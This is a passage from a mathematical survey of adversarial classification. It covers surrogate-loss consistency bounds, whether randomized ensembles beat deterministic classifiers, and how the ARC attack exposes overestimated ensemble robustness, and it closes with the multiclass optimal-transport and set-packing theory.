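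The union and the intersection themselves are always optimal, as *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) notes. The inequality from robust statistics in the last section explains why. Applied to each class, it gives

$$R_\varepsilon(A_1\cup A_2)+R_\varepsilon(A_1\cap A_2)\le R_\varepsilon(A_1)+R_\varepsilon(A_2).$$

Since both risks on the right are minimal, both on the left must be minimal too. But the regions in between can have higher risk. In the ball example, the empty region and the whole space are optimal, but the whole space without its centre has adversarial risk 1.

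An equivalent condition is that, under some optimal attack, no mass lies where the two labels are exactly equally likely. For example, suppose the earlier pair of conflicting points have masses 0.7 and 0.3, and the heavier one has label $+1$. The best logistic score at the meeting place is $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$, so a function with nearly minimal surrogate risk must have a score close to this there. Its score also cannot drop to zero or below elsewhere within reach of the $+1$ point, because the attacker would move the point there and raise its loss from 0.36 to at least 0.69. The classifier therefore labels the heavier point correctly under every attack, which is optimal. If the masses are equal, the best score is 0 and the surrogate risk does not determine the sign. Frank's proof that consistency fails without uniqueness exploits this by assigning small scores whose signs give a suboptimal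 classifier.

For two Gaussian classes on a line with equal priors and equal spread, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique exactly when $\varepsilon$ is less than half the distance between the means. In the running example, a convex loss is therefore adversarially consistent for every budget below 1 and inconsistent from 1 onwards, where no classifier does better than guessing. If the Gaussians have the same mean but different spreads, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique for every budget. Frank cites a distribution for which the optimal classifier on clean data is unique but the adversarial Bayes classifier is not unique for any positive budget. General conditions for uniqueness are still unknown.

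These results also assume that training can choose any measurable function. Awasthi and colleagues point out that a loss that is consistent over all functions may not be consistent over a limited hypothesis set, such as the networks of one architecture.

### How much error a small surrogate gap allows

Consistency says nothing about speed. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, bounds the excess adversarial risk, meaning the amount above the minimum, by a multiple of the excess surrogate risk. Suppose that under some attack that is optimal for the surrogate loss, the probability of $+1$ differs from 1/2 by at least $a$ at almost every attacked input. Then

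$$R_\varepsilon(f)-\min R_\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{R_\varepsilon^\varphi(f)-\min R_\varepsilon^\varphi}{\varphi(0)-C^*_\varphi(\tfrac12-a)},$$

provided that the denominator is positive.

In one of Frank's examples, the data lie on two intervals at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. The label is $+1$ with probability 1/4 on the left interval and 3/4 on the right, so $a=1/4$. The multiple is about 5 for the hinge loss and 20 for the logistic loss. So if the logistic risk is within 0.001 of its minimum, the adversarial risk is within 0.02 of its minimum. With $a=0.01$, the multiple for the logistic loss is about 13,000, so the same gap gives no guarantee.

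For an adversarially consistent loss, the bound holds with $a=0$ and so applies to every distribution. For the ramp loss, the multiple is 1, because the ramp loss is never below the 0-1 loss and the two minimum risks are equal. If the lowest adversarial risk is zero, the multiple is $1/\varphi(0)$ (1.44 for the logistic loss), because every point the attacker can get misclassified has a loss of at least $\varphi(0)$.

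When the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique but the probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1/2, Frank proves a weaker bound that depends on how much of the attacked data has probabilities near 1/2. In the running Gaussian example, the probability of $+1$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 for 10% of the data without an attacker, and for 28% at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 96% at $\varepsilon=0.9$ under the optimal attack. The guarantee weakens as this share grows and disappears at $\varepsilon=1$. It is not known whether any of these general bounds is the best possible.

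### Giving the attacker a different objective

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), Alexander Robey, Fabian Latorre and colleagues proposed changing the attacker's objective instead of the loss. The defender still minimizes a surrogate, which makes sense because a suitably scaled surrogate is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. But an attacker who maximizes this upper bound may miss an allowed perturbation that would cause an error. In their formulation, the attacker instead maximizes the amount by which a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's score.

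The two attackers can differ when there are three or more labels. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and each of two wrong labels 0.30, while another gives the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.55. Cross-entropy is higher for the first perturbation (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second causes an error.

With two labels and a decreasing loss, both attackers minimize the margin $yf(x')$, so they choose the same perturbations. The new objective therefore does not fix the ball example, where $f_n$ still has a nearly minimal surrogate risk and an adversarial risk of 1. Robey and colleagues reported that their method was about as robust as standard adversarial training and did not lose robustness late in training. This is evidence that the attacker's objective affects training, but it does not show that the resulting classifiers are close to optimal.

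## Whether a two-class classifier gains by randomizing

Two theorems about two-class problems reach opposite conclusions because they describe different games. Pinot and colleagues prove that their game has no pure equilibrium and that some mixture beats any given deterministic classifier. Mixing helps there because the game penalizes the attacker for moving points. Pydi and Jog prove that a pure equilibrium exists in Euclidean space, so no mixture can beat the best deterministic classifier. Without a penalty for moving points, a mixture can still beat every classifier in a limited hypothesis set, but some vote among its members always does at least as well.

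### When the attacker pays to move points

In Pinot and colleagues' game, the attacker's payoff is the error rate minus $\lambda\Omega$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and $\Omega$ is either the share of the data that the attacker moves or the average distance of the moves. This penalty represents limited computing power or the risk of detection. Without it, the attacker might alter every image from a self-driving car's camera, which Pinot and colleagues consider unrealistic. They also assume that the classifier's score is continuous, that the attacker sends each input to a single destination, and that both classes have some probability mass in every part of the input space.

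Their proof uses the best attack on an arbitrary classifier $h$. Suppose $\Omega$ is the share of the data moved. Pushing a correctly classified point across the decision boundary gains the attacker $1-\lambda$, and any other move loses $\lambda$, so the attacker moves exactly the correctly classified points within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. Afterwards, the strip of width $\varepsilon$ on the $+1$ side of the boundary contains no $+1$ points, but it still contains the $-1$ points that $h$ already misclassified, which the attacker had no reason to move. The defender would do better to label the strip $-1$, so $h$ is not a best response to the best attack on it. This is true of every $h$, so there is no pure equilibrium. If $\Omega$ instead depends on the distance moved, the attacker moves the same points only as far as the boundary, where a score of zero counts as an error, and the strip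 again loses its $+1$ points.

In the earlier example, the classes are the Gaussians $N(-1,1)$ and $N(1,1)$, with equal priors and $\varepsilon=0.5$. Under the best attack, the sign rule errs on 30.9% of the data. A defender who swaps the sign rule's labels near zero, answering $-1$ between 0 and 0.5 and $+1$ between $-0.5$ and 0, errs on 6.7% of the same attacked data. But the new classifier has more boundaries to attack, and its own adversarial risk is 50%.

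Pinot and colleagues concede that this example has a pure equilibrium, which they call trivial, when moves carry no penalty. The defender uses the sign rule, and the attacker makes the full shift of each class towards the other, as in the transport problem. Many of the attacker's moves do not change the sign rule's answer, but they stop the defender from gaining by relabelling the strips. For any positive $\lambda$, the attacker does better without those moves, so the exact equilibrium no longer holds.

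The game still has an approximate equilibrium. Suppose the defender plays the sign rule and the attacker plays the full shift, and let $\Omega$ be the share of the data moved. The defender cannot gain by deviating, because the penalty does not depend on the classifier. By deviating, the attacker can reduce its penalty by at most $\lambda$ and cannot cause more errors. The pair is therefore a $\lambda$-approximate equilibrium, and the duality gap is at most $\lambda$. Pinot and colleagues infer from their theorem that the gap is always positive, but this does not follow, because a game without an equilibrium can still have a value.

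In their second theorem, $h_1$ is any classifier and $h_2$ is a best response to the best attack on $h_1$. If the defender mixes the two, playing $h_1$ with a probability $\alpha$ above both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ and $h_2$ otherwise, the attacker's best payoff is lower than against $h_1$ alone. In the Gaussian example with $\lambda=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.95$, this payoff falls from 0.294 to 0.281.

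This gain also depends on the penalty for moving points. Playing $h_2$ exposes correctly classified points at a distance between 0.5 and 1 from zero, since the attacker can now move them into a strip that $h_2$ labels wrongly. The attacker does not do so, because the move succeeds only 5% of the time and carries a penalty of 0.1. Without the penalty, the attacker makes the move, and the mixture has an adversarial risk of 0.311, slightly worse than the sign rule's 0.309. The theorem also requires the probability of playing $h_2$ to be below $\lambda$, so the gain it guarantees vanishes as $\lambda$ approaches 0.

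### Classifiers that fail in different places

With free moves, mixing can still help if the hypothesis set is limited, as the three-point example showed. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) measure how much it helps in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. They compare the problem to matching pennies, a game where two players each show one side of a coin and one of them wins if the sides match. An attacker who can fool either of two classifiers, but needs a different perturbation for each, has to guess which classifier the defender will draw.

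For a mixture $\mu$ and a data point $(x,y)$, the matching-penny gap is

$$\pi_\mu(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mu}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell(f,(x',y))\Big]-\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mu}\,\ell(f,(x',y)).$$

The first term is the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker can fool at this point, each with its own perturbation. The second is the largest probability of classifiers that a single perturbation can fool. Averaged over the data, the first term becomes the average adversarial risk of the members and the second becomes the adversarial risk of the mixture. Hence

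$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mu}\,R_\varepsilon(f)-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\pi_\mu(x,y).$$

In the three-point example, $f_1$ and $f_2$ both have adversarial risk 1. At the point 0, the attacker can fool either classifier but not both at once, so the even mixture has a gap of 1/2. That point has half of the mass, so the expected gap is 1/4 and the mixture's risk is 1 - 1/4 = 3/4, as before.

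A mixture therefore beats the best classifier in the hypothesis set exactly when its expected gap exceeds the difference between its members' average risk and the lowest risk in the set. This means that mixing in a much weaker classifier helps only if the gap is large.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example in the plane with linear classifiers and $\varepsilon=1$. The two classifiers answer $+1$ when these scores are positive:

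$$g_1(x)=0.825x_1+0.565x_2+0.537,\qquad g_2(x)=-0.825x_1+0.565x_2+0.537.$$

| Point | Label | Mass | $g_1$ under attack | $g_2$ under attack | Error of the even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,\,1)$ | $+1$ | 1/2 | Correct | Correct | 0 |
| $(-2.7,\,1.1)$ | $-1$ | 1/6 | Correct | Wrong | 1/2 |
| $(2.7,\,1.1)$ | $-1$ | 1/6 | Wrong | Correct | 1/2 |
| $(0,\,-2)$ | $-1$ | 1/6 | Wrong | Wrong | 1/2 |

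Each classifier has an adversarial risk of 1/3, and the even mixture has a risk of 1/4. The difference comes from the last point, which the attacker would have to move up by 1.05, just over the budget, to fool both classifiers. The gap at that point is 1/2, so the expected gap is 1/12.

No single linear classifier has a risk below 1/3. One with lower risk would have to be safe at $(0,1)$, which has half the mass, and at two of the other three points. It cannot be safe at both outer points, because $(0,1)$ lies almost exactly between them. The remaining possibility is that it is safe at $(0,1)$, $(0,-2)$ and one outer point. If its weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$, with $w_1^2+w_2^2=1$, safety at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-2)$ requires $w_2>2/3$, and adding the left-hand point requires $w_1>0.765$. This is impossible, because the squares of these bounds sum to more than 1. The right-hand point is ruled out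 by symmetry.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose the data consist of one point with label $+1$, and the hypothesis set contains every linear classifier whose boundary just touches the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it. The attacker can fool each classifier only by moving the point to where that classifier's boundary touches the ball, so a uniform mixture has adversarial risk 0, although each classifier alone has risk 1. The gap is always zero, however, for classifiers with parallel boundaries, such as different thresholds on a line. If the attacker can fool two of them on the same data point, one perturbation fools both.

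### How much two classifiers can gain

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out the case of two classifiers completely. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be their adversarial risks, and let $m$ be the share of the data on which the attacker can fool either one but not both at once. If the defender plays the first with probability $p$, the gap at each of these points is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, so the mixture's risk is

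$$pR_1+(1-p)R_2-m\min(p,\,1-p).$$

This is a straight line on each side of $p=1/2$, so its minimum is at 0, 1/2 or 1. The defender should therefore draw both classifiers equally often or use only the better one. The even mixture has risk $\tfrac12(R_1+R_2-m)$, which is lower than both $R_1$ and $R_2$ exactly when $m>|R_1-R_2|$.

Since $m$ cannot exceed $R_1$ or $R_2$, the even mixture's risk is at least half the worse member's risk. Mixing two classifiers that both have a risk of 0.5 can lower the risk to 0.25 at best. These results hold for any number of labels. Dbouk and Shanbhag also give a short list of candidate weights for three classifiers, but the list becomes too long to enumerate for larger mixtures.

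### Replacing a mixture with a vote

As with the conflict graph, thresholding can turn any probabilistic classifier with two labels into a deterministic one that is at least as robust. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the probabilistic classifier answers $+1$ at $x$. For a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, let $h_t$ be the deterministic classifier that answers $+1$ when $h(x)>t$.

Consider a data point with label $-1$. The attacker's best move makes the probabilistic classifier err with probability $\sup h(x')$, taken over the inputs within reach. The attacker can fool $h_t$ exactly when some input within reach has $h(x')>t$, which means when $t$ is below $\sup h(x')$. So the share of thresholds at which the attacker succeeds equals the probability of error. For a point with label $+1$, both numbers equal $1-\inf h(x')$. Averaging over the data gives

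$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\int_0^1 R_\varepsilon(h_t)\,dt.$$

At least one $h_t$ therefore has an adversarial risk no higher than that of $h$. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues state the equality for functions $h$ that are continuous or take finitely many values, and an inequality for other functions. But the two sides can differ only at a single threshold for each data point, which does not affect the integral, so the equality holds in general.

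For a mixture, $h(x)$ is the total weight of the members that output $+1$, so $h_t$ is a weighted vote. A mixture of $n$ classifiers gives at most $2^n$ different votes, and only $n$ if the weights are equal. The linear example has two. The first outputs $+1$ if either $g_1$ or $g_2$ does, and its adversarial risk is 1/2 because the attacker can make it output $+1$ at all three $-1$ points. The second outputs $+1$ only if both do, and its adversarial risk is 0 because the attacker can never make both classifiers output $+1$ at a $-1$ point. The mixture's risk is the average of these, 1/4, so the defender does better by using the second vote alone. Its $+1$ region is a wedge, which no linear classifier can produce.

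In the drawing that Pinot and colleagues use to motivate mixing, a single classifier also does better than the mixture. They count 8 successful attacks on the best classifier for clean data, 7 after adversarial training, and an average of 6.5 on an even mixture of two classifiers. By their count, 2 of the attacks on the mixture always succeed, 6 succeed only when the defender draws the first classifier, and 3 succeed only when the defender draws the second. Always using the second classifier would therefore allow 5 successful attacks.

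A defender who doesn't know which threshold is best can draw $t$ once at random and then keep it. Averaged over this draw, the adversarial risk equals that of the original probabilistic classifier, even if the attacker learns $t$. With two labels, the defender therefore doesn't need to keep any draws secret.

The same theorem applies to defences that add random noise to the input. For these defences, $h_t$ outputs $+1$ if the underlying classifier does so for more than a share $t$ of the possible noise values. With $t=1/2$, this is randomized smoothing, a deterministic method that can come with a proof of robustness. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that, for any such defence, smoothing with some threshold $t$, possibly not $1/2$, is at least as robust.

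These replacements have drawbacks. A vote requires running every member on each input, whereas a mixture runs only one. Smoothing requires many noisy copies of each input to estimate $h(x)$. The most robust threshold can also be worse on clean data, as in the three-point example. The argument works only for two labels, because with three or more a mixture can beat every deterministic classifier.

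### Hypothesis sets that gain nothing from mixing

If the hypothesis set contains all the votes among its members, mixing cannot lower the best adversarial risk. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a simple test for whether the set contains every vote over a finite mixture. It does if the union and the intersection of any two members' $+1$ regions are also $+1$ regions of members. This is sufficient because a vote answers $+1$ at $x$ when some group of members whose total weight exceeds the threshold $t$ all answer $+1$ there, so the vote's $+1$ region is a union of intersections of the members' $+1$ regions.

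The set of all measurable regions passes this test, which is consistent with Pydi and Jog's theorem. Classifiers on a line that output $+1$ above some threshold also pass, because the union or intersection of two such half-lines is another half-line. Linear classifiers in the plane fail, as the wedge shows, and networks of a fixed size generally fail too. A larger network could run several small ones and count their votes, so for two classes the argument for mixing small networks is computational.

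The matching-penny gap also explains the slack in an inequality from the previous section, which said that the risks of $A_1\cup A_2$ and $A_1\cap A_2$ sum to at most the risks of $A_1$ and $A_2$. The union and the intersection are the two votes of an even mixture, so by the threshold formula the mixture's risk is the average of theirs. Comparing this with the gap formula gives

$$R_\varepsilon(A_1)+R_\varepsilon(A_2)-R_\varepsilon(A_1\cup A_2)-R_\varepsilon(A_1\cap A_2)=2\,\mathbb{E}\,\pi_\mu.$$

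If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are optimal among all measurable regions, the left side cannot be positive, so the gap is zero at almost every data point. Mixing two optimal classifiers therefore gives no improvement, even if they disagree.

### What stronger attacks found

Pinot and colleagues tested mixing on CIFAR-10 in 2020. They trained one network adversarially and a second in the ordinary way on attacks against the first, then chose between them at random, using the first with probability 80%. Under a gradient attack with a budget of 8/255, the mixture was 55% accurate, compared with 42% for standard adversarial training. Part of the difference came from the first network, which they had selected for its accuracy under attack and which scored 46% by itself. On CIFAR-100, the mixture was 40% accurate and standard adversarial training 26%.

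They gave the attack the exact probabilities of the two networks, and checked that doubling its steps from 100 to 200 made no difference and that raising the budget drove the accuracy to zero. But 55% was still higher than the true accuracy under attack. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, the second network in such a mixture has an adversarial risk of 1, which means the attacker can fool it on any input. The attacker can fool the first network on at least 54% of the data, and there the mixture errs at least 80% of the time. On the rest, it errs at least 20% of the time. The accuracy under the best attack is therefore at most $0.46\cdot0.8+0.54\cdot0.2$, or about 48%.

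In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag explained why the attack had missed so many errors. The attack followed the gradient of the average loss. For linear classifiers, each step is the same as a step against a single classifier whose weights are a combination of the members' weights. That classifier need not belong to the mixture, and a perturbation aimed at it may fool none of the members.

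For example, let an input at the origin of the plane have label $+1$, and let two classifiers with equal weights have scores $x_1+0.9$ and $x_2+0.9$. The attacker has a budget of 1. Moving the input left by 1 makes the first classifier misclassify it, and moving it down by 1 does the same to the second, so the mixture errs half the time under either attack. The average gradient points diagonally between these two directions. A diagonal move of length 1 changes each coordinate by only 0.71, so both classifiers still classify the input correctly. Yet the average cross-entropy is higher after the diagonal move (0.60) than after the move left or down (0.54). A more thorough search for the highest average loss would therefore choose a move that causes no errors.

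ARC, Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, instead goes through the members one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each, it moves the perturbation towards that member's nearest decision boundary and keeps the change only if the mixture's accuracy does not rise. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that for two-class linear classifiers that are all correct on the clean input, ARC finds a perturbation that fools some member whenever such a perturbation exists. It may not find the most damaging one. For networks, ARC uses a linear approximation at each step, so its results are still upper bounds on the true accuracy.

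*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* reports these accuracies for two-network mixtures trained by Pinot and colleagues' method, with a budget of 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet):

| Dataset | Single network, gradient attack | Mixture, gradient attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
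| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

In every case the mixture looked better than the single network under the gradient attack but was worse under ARC. The same was true of four other network architectures on CIFAR-10. Ten random restarts did not help the gradient attack, which measured 63.0% with them and 61.1% without, as one would expect if it was maximizing the wrong quantity.

The mixtures used the first network about 90% of the time. If the second network were wrong on every attacked image, the CIFAR-10 mixture's accuracy would be 90% of the first network's 45.7%, or 41.1%. Its measured accuracy under ARC was 40.7%, so the second network seems to have contributed almost nothing. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the weights, the best choice under ARC was always to use the first network alone.

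They also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each was about 87% accurate on attacks designed for one of the others but failed completely on attacks designed for itself. If no perturbation could fool two of them at once, an even mixture would be 67% accurate. The mixture's measured accuracy was 43.4% under the gradient attack and 14.9% under ARC. Attacks on one network seldom transferred to another, but perturbations that fooled several at once were still common, so low transfer is weak evidence of a large matching-penny gap.

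Later results are more modest than the original claim. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, Pinot and colleagues' method again did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10, and the best mixture gained only about two points. In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed BARRE, a training method that adds networks to the mixture one by one. They claim that it matches the robustness of adversarial training and of a leading deterministic ensemble with a fraction of the computation per input. That ensemble needs about four times the computation of a single network because it runs all its members. By their account, the advantage of a randomized ensemble is that it needs less computation, and it is no more robust than the alternatives.

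### An attacker who can try again

Adversarial risk counts one attempt per input, but many real attackers can submit the same input repeatedly. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mention work by Keane Lucas and others in which the attacker gets $N$ independent attempts and succeeds if the classifier errs at least once. They do not analyze this case because they study expected accuracy, the long-run share of correct answers.

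Against an attacker who needs only one error, randomizing can make the defender worse off. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, at least one of $N$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^N$. With $q=1/2$, this is 97% after five attempts. In the linear example, the attacker can fool the even mixture half the time at each of the three $-1$ points, so the mixture's risk after $N$ attempts is $\tfrac12(1-2^{-N})$. This is 1/4 for one attempt but 3/8 for two, above the 1/3 of a single linear classifier. With unlimited attempts, the attacker eventually succeeds at every point where they can fool at least one classifier that has positive probability in the mixture, so the mixture's risk is at least that of its worst member. The vote that answers $+1$ only when both classifiers do has a risk of 0 however often the attacker tries.

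## More than two classes: joint transport and the return of randomization

With two labels, thresholding turns any mixture into a deterministic classifier that is at least as robust. This can fail with three labels. Suppose each of three classes has one point of mass 1/3, the points are the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1, and $\varepsilon=0.55$. Any two corners are less than $2\varepsilon=1.1$ apart, so the attacker can move both to a common input. But the attacker can't move all three to a common input, because even the centre of the triangle is $1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$ from each corner.

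A deterministic classifier can protect at most one corner, because it gives only one label to an input that the attacker can reach from two corners. Its adversarial risk is therefore at least 2/3, and a classifier that gives every input the same label attains this bound.

A probabilistic classifier can do better by predicting each of the two classes with probability 1/2 where the balls around two corners overlap, and predicting the corner's class where there is only one ball. Each prediction is then correct with probability at least 1/2 under any attack, so the adversarial risk is at most 1/2. The attacker can force a risk of at least 1/2 by sending half of each corner's mass to the midpoint of each adjacent side. Each of the three midpoints then holds mass 1/6 from each of two classes, so every classifier errs on at least 1/6 there, for a total of at least 1/2. The value of the game is therefore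 1/2, but the min-max over deterministic classifiers is 2/3, which leaves a duality gap of 1/6.

An even mixture of two deterministic classifiers achieves the same risk. Number the corners 1, 2 and 3. The first classifier answers 1 where balls 1 and 2 overlap, 2 where balls 2 and 3 overlap, and 3 where balls 3 and 1 overlap. The second answers with the other ball's number in each overlap. The attacker can fool either classifier at every corner, so each has an adversarial risk of 1, but no single perturbation fools both. By contrast, an even mixture of the three constant classifiers, each of which is optimal among deterministic classifiers, has a risk of 2/3.

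The advantage exists only for a narrow range of budgets:

| Budget | Best deterministic risk | Best probabilistic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| From 0.5 to just below 0.577 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.577 or more | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The advantage of randomizing also depends on keeping the drawn classifier secret, which a two-class defender does not need to do. An attacker who learns which classifier the defender drew faces a deterministic classifier and can cause an error of at least 2/3. Repeated attempts also remove the advantage. If the defender draws a new classifier for each attempt, two attempts fool the probabilistic classifier with probability 3/4, which is worse than the constant classifier's error of 2/3.

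### What an odd cycle of conflicts changes

Let $q_i$ be the probability that a classifier answers correctly at corner $i$ under the worst attack. Since each pair of corners has a common reachable input, the defender's problem is to maximize $\tfrac13(q_1+q_2+q_3)$ subject to

$$q_1+q_2\le1,\qquad q_2+q_3\le1,\qquad q_3+q_1\le1.$$

The solution is $q_1=q_2=q_3=\tfrac12$. A deterministic classifier needs every $q_i$ to be 0 or 1, and then at most one can be 1. In a two-class problem the conflict graph is bipartite, so this kind of linear programme always has an optimal solution made of zeros and ones. The triangle's conflict graph is an odd cycle, so a defender cannot alternate between protecting a point and giving it up all the way around. Protecting every point half the time can therefore be better.

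When $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.577, the adversary can move points from all three corners to the centre, which adds the constraint $q_1+q_2+q_3\le1$. The best accuracy falls to 1/3, and randomizing no longer helps.

The conflict graph is the same at $\varepsilon=0.55$ and $\varepsilon=0.6$, but the value of the game rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A list of conflicting pairs is enough to compute the value when there are two classes, but with more classes one must also know which larger groups of points have a common reachable input.

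### Transport among several classes at once

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, developed a theory of transport that handles such groups. Let $\mu_i$ be the part of the data with label $i$, so that its total mass is the prior probability of class $i$. The attacker turns each $\mu_i$ into some $\tilde\mu_i$ within reach. The best reply is to give each input the label with the most mass there. The accuracy of this reply is the total mass of the smallest measure $\lambda$ that is at least as large as every $\tilde\mu_i$. Hence

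$$\text{least adversarial risk}=1-\min\big\{\lambda(\mathcal X):\ \lambda\ge\tilde\mu_i \text{ for every class } i\big\},$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the input space and the minimum is over $\lambda$ and all the attacker's options. In the triangle, $\lambda$ has mass 1/6 at each of the three midpoints, for a total of 1/2.

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim call this a generalized barycenter problem. The ordinary barycenter problem is to find a single distribution onto which several others can be moved with as little movement as possible. Here each class has to cover only part of $\lambda$, and the attacker tries to keep $\lambda$ small by making the classes overlap as much as possible. The theory also covers attackers who are penalized for movement instead of having a fixed budget.

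The attacker's problem can also be stated in terms of groups of points. For each non-empty set $A$ of classes, the attacker forms groups containing one point from each class in $A$ and merges equal amounts of mass from the points in each group. The measure $\pi_A$ gives the amount taken from each point in a group. Some input must be reachable from every point in the group, and the groups must use up all the mass of every class. When a group merges mass $m$ from each of $|A|$ points, the best classifier is right on $m$ and wrong on $(|A|-1)m$. The attacker therefore minimizes the total mass of the $\pi_A$. This is a form of multimarginal optimal transport, which couples several distributions at once. With two classes, the only groups are single points and pairs, and the adversarial risk is the mass of the pairs, as in the two-class transport formula.

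The attacker can sometimes cause more error by merging smaller groups of points. Let $\varepsilon=1$ and place six points of mass 1/6 along three rays that leave the origin at 120° to each other. Each ray has an inner point at distance 1 and an outer point at distance 3. The inner points belong to three different classes, and each outer point belongs to a different class from its inner neighbour. If the attacker merges all three inner points at the origin, the error is 1/3. If the attacker instead merges each inner point with its outer neighbour midway between them, the error is 1/2. The attacker cannot do better, because a deterministic classifier can protect all three outer points, which limits the error to 1/2.

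With $K$ classes, no group needs more than $K$ points, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with $K$. Ten classes with 100 examples each give $100^{10}=10^{20}$ ways to choose one example from every class. García Trillos and colleagues warn that standard multimarginal algorithms may require too much computation beyond about four classes.

### The minimax equality for probabilistic classifiers

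The defender's side of the transport problem is its dual:

$$\max_{g}\ \sum_i\int g_i\,d\mu_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in A}g_i(x_i)\le1$$

for every set $A$ of classes and every group of points $x_i$ with a common reachable input. The number $g_i(x)$ is the probability of a correct answer at $x$ under the worst attack, like $q_i$ in the triangle. To turn a solution with non-negative $g_i$ into a classifier, give label $i$ at each input $z$ a probability equal to the largest $g_i(x)$ among the points $x$ from which the attacker can reach $z$. The constraints ensure that these probabilities add up to at most 1, and the classifier can assign any remainder to an arbitrary label.

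García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim prove that the attacker's problem and its dual have the same value, and that their solutions give an equilibrium. The minimax equality therefore holds for any number of classes if the defender can choose any probabilistic classifier. If the defender must use a deterministic classifier, the equality can fail, as it does in the triangle example.

The budget makes it harder to prove that an optimal classifier exists. The cost of a move jumps from zero to infinity at distance $\varepsilon$, so the classifier built from the dual may not be Borel measurable. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, solve this by approximating the cost from below with bounded costs that change gradually. The dual has continuous solutions for these costs, and a limit argument extends the result to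 the original cost. They conclude that a Borel optimal probabilistic classifier and an optimal attack exist for any number of classes in Euclidean space, and in any complete separable space where bounded sets have compact closure.

With two classes, thresholding this classifier at almost any level gives an optimal deterministic classifier that is Borel, whereas earlier existence proofs guaranteed only a universally measurable one. With three or more classes, the theorem does not provide an optimal deterministic classifier.

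The same probabilistic classifier is optimal against an attacker whose moves must be strictly shorter than $\varepsilon$, except perhaps at countably many budgets where the two versions of the game have different values. In the triangle, the exceptions are 1/2 and $1/\sqrt3$. At a budget of 1/2, the value is 1/2 if the attacker may move points by the full distance and 0 otherwise.

Such jumps also make it harder to estimate the value from a sample. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, give an example with three classes whose balls just meet at one point. Moving one class away by an arbitrarily small distance separates its ball from the other two. If the classes have equal mass, the value then drops from 2/3 to 1/3.

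For sufficiently regular transport costs, Kim and Kwon prove that the value computed from a large sample is approximately normally distributed around its expectation if the dual solution is unique. They prove that it is unique for two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports. They also prove that the optimal attack is unique for any number of classes. This last result cannot extend to a strict budget, because the one-dimensional Gaussian example had two optimal attacks.

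### Deterministic classifiers and set packing

In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) ask which data give probabilistic classifiers an advantage. They consider finitely many data points and use the conflict hypergraph, which Dai and colleagues introduced. A hypergraph is like a graph, except that an edge, called a hyperedge, can contain any number of points. In the conflict hypergraph, a set of points from different classes is a hyperedge if the attacker can move them all to the same input.

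A deterministic classifier can protect at most one point of each hyperedge. A set of points that meets this condition is called a packing, and every packing has a classifier that protects it. The lowest deterministic risk is therefore 1 minus the mass of the heaviest packing. A probabilistic classifier can protect each point $i$ with probability $q_i$, as long as the probabilities in each hyperedge add up to at most 1. Minimising its risk is a linear programme known as fractional set packing. The deterministic problem requires each $q_i$ to be 0 or 1, which makes it much harder to solve in general.

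The difference between the two risks can be positive only if the data contain at least one of these structures:

- a set of points that conflict in pairs but have no common reachable input, such as the triangle;
- an odd hole, which is a cycle of five or more points, odd in number, with no conflicts except between neighbours;
- an odd antihole, which is a set of points whose non-conflicting pairs form an odd hole.

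If the data contain none of the three structures, some deterministic classifier is optimal regardless of the points' masses. If the data contain at least one, probabilistic classifiers have an advantage for some choice of masses. The proof uses the theory of perfect graphs, which are the graphs without odd holes or odd antiholes. Two-class data contain none of the three structures.

Five points at the corners of a regular pentagon with side 1 form an odd hole when $\varepsilon=0.55$, because only neighbours conflict. If the points have equal mass, a deterministic classifier can protect at most two of them, so its risk is at least 3/5. A probabilistic classifier can protect every point half the time, which reduces the risk by 1/10, to 1/2. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give each point its own class, but three classes are enough, since labelling the points 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 around the pentagon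 gives neighbours different classes.

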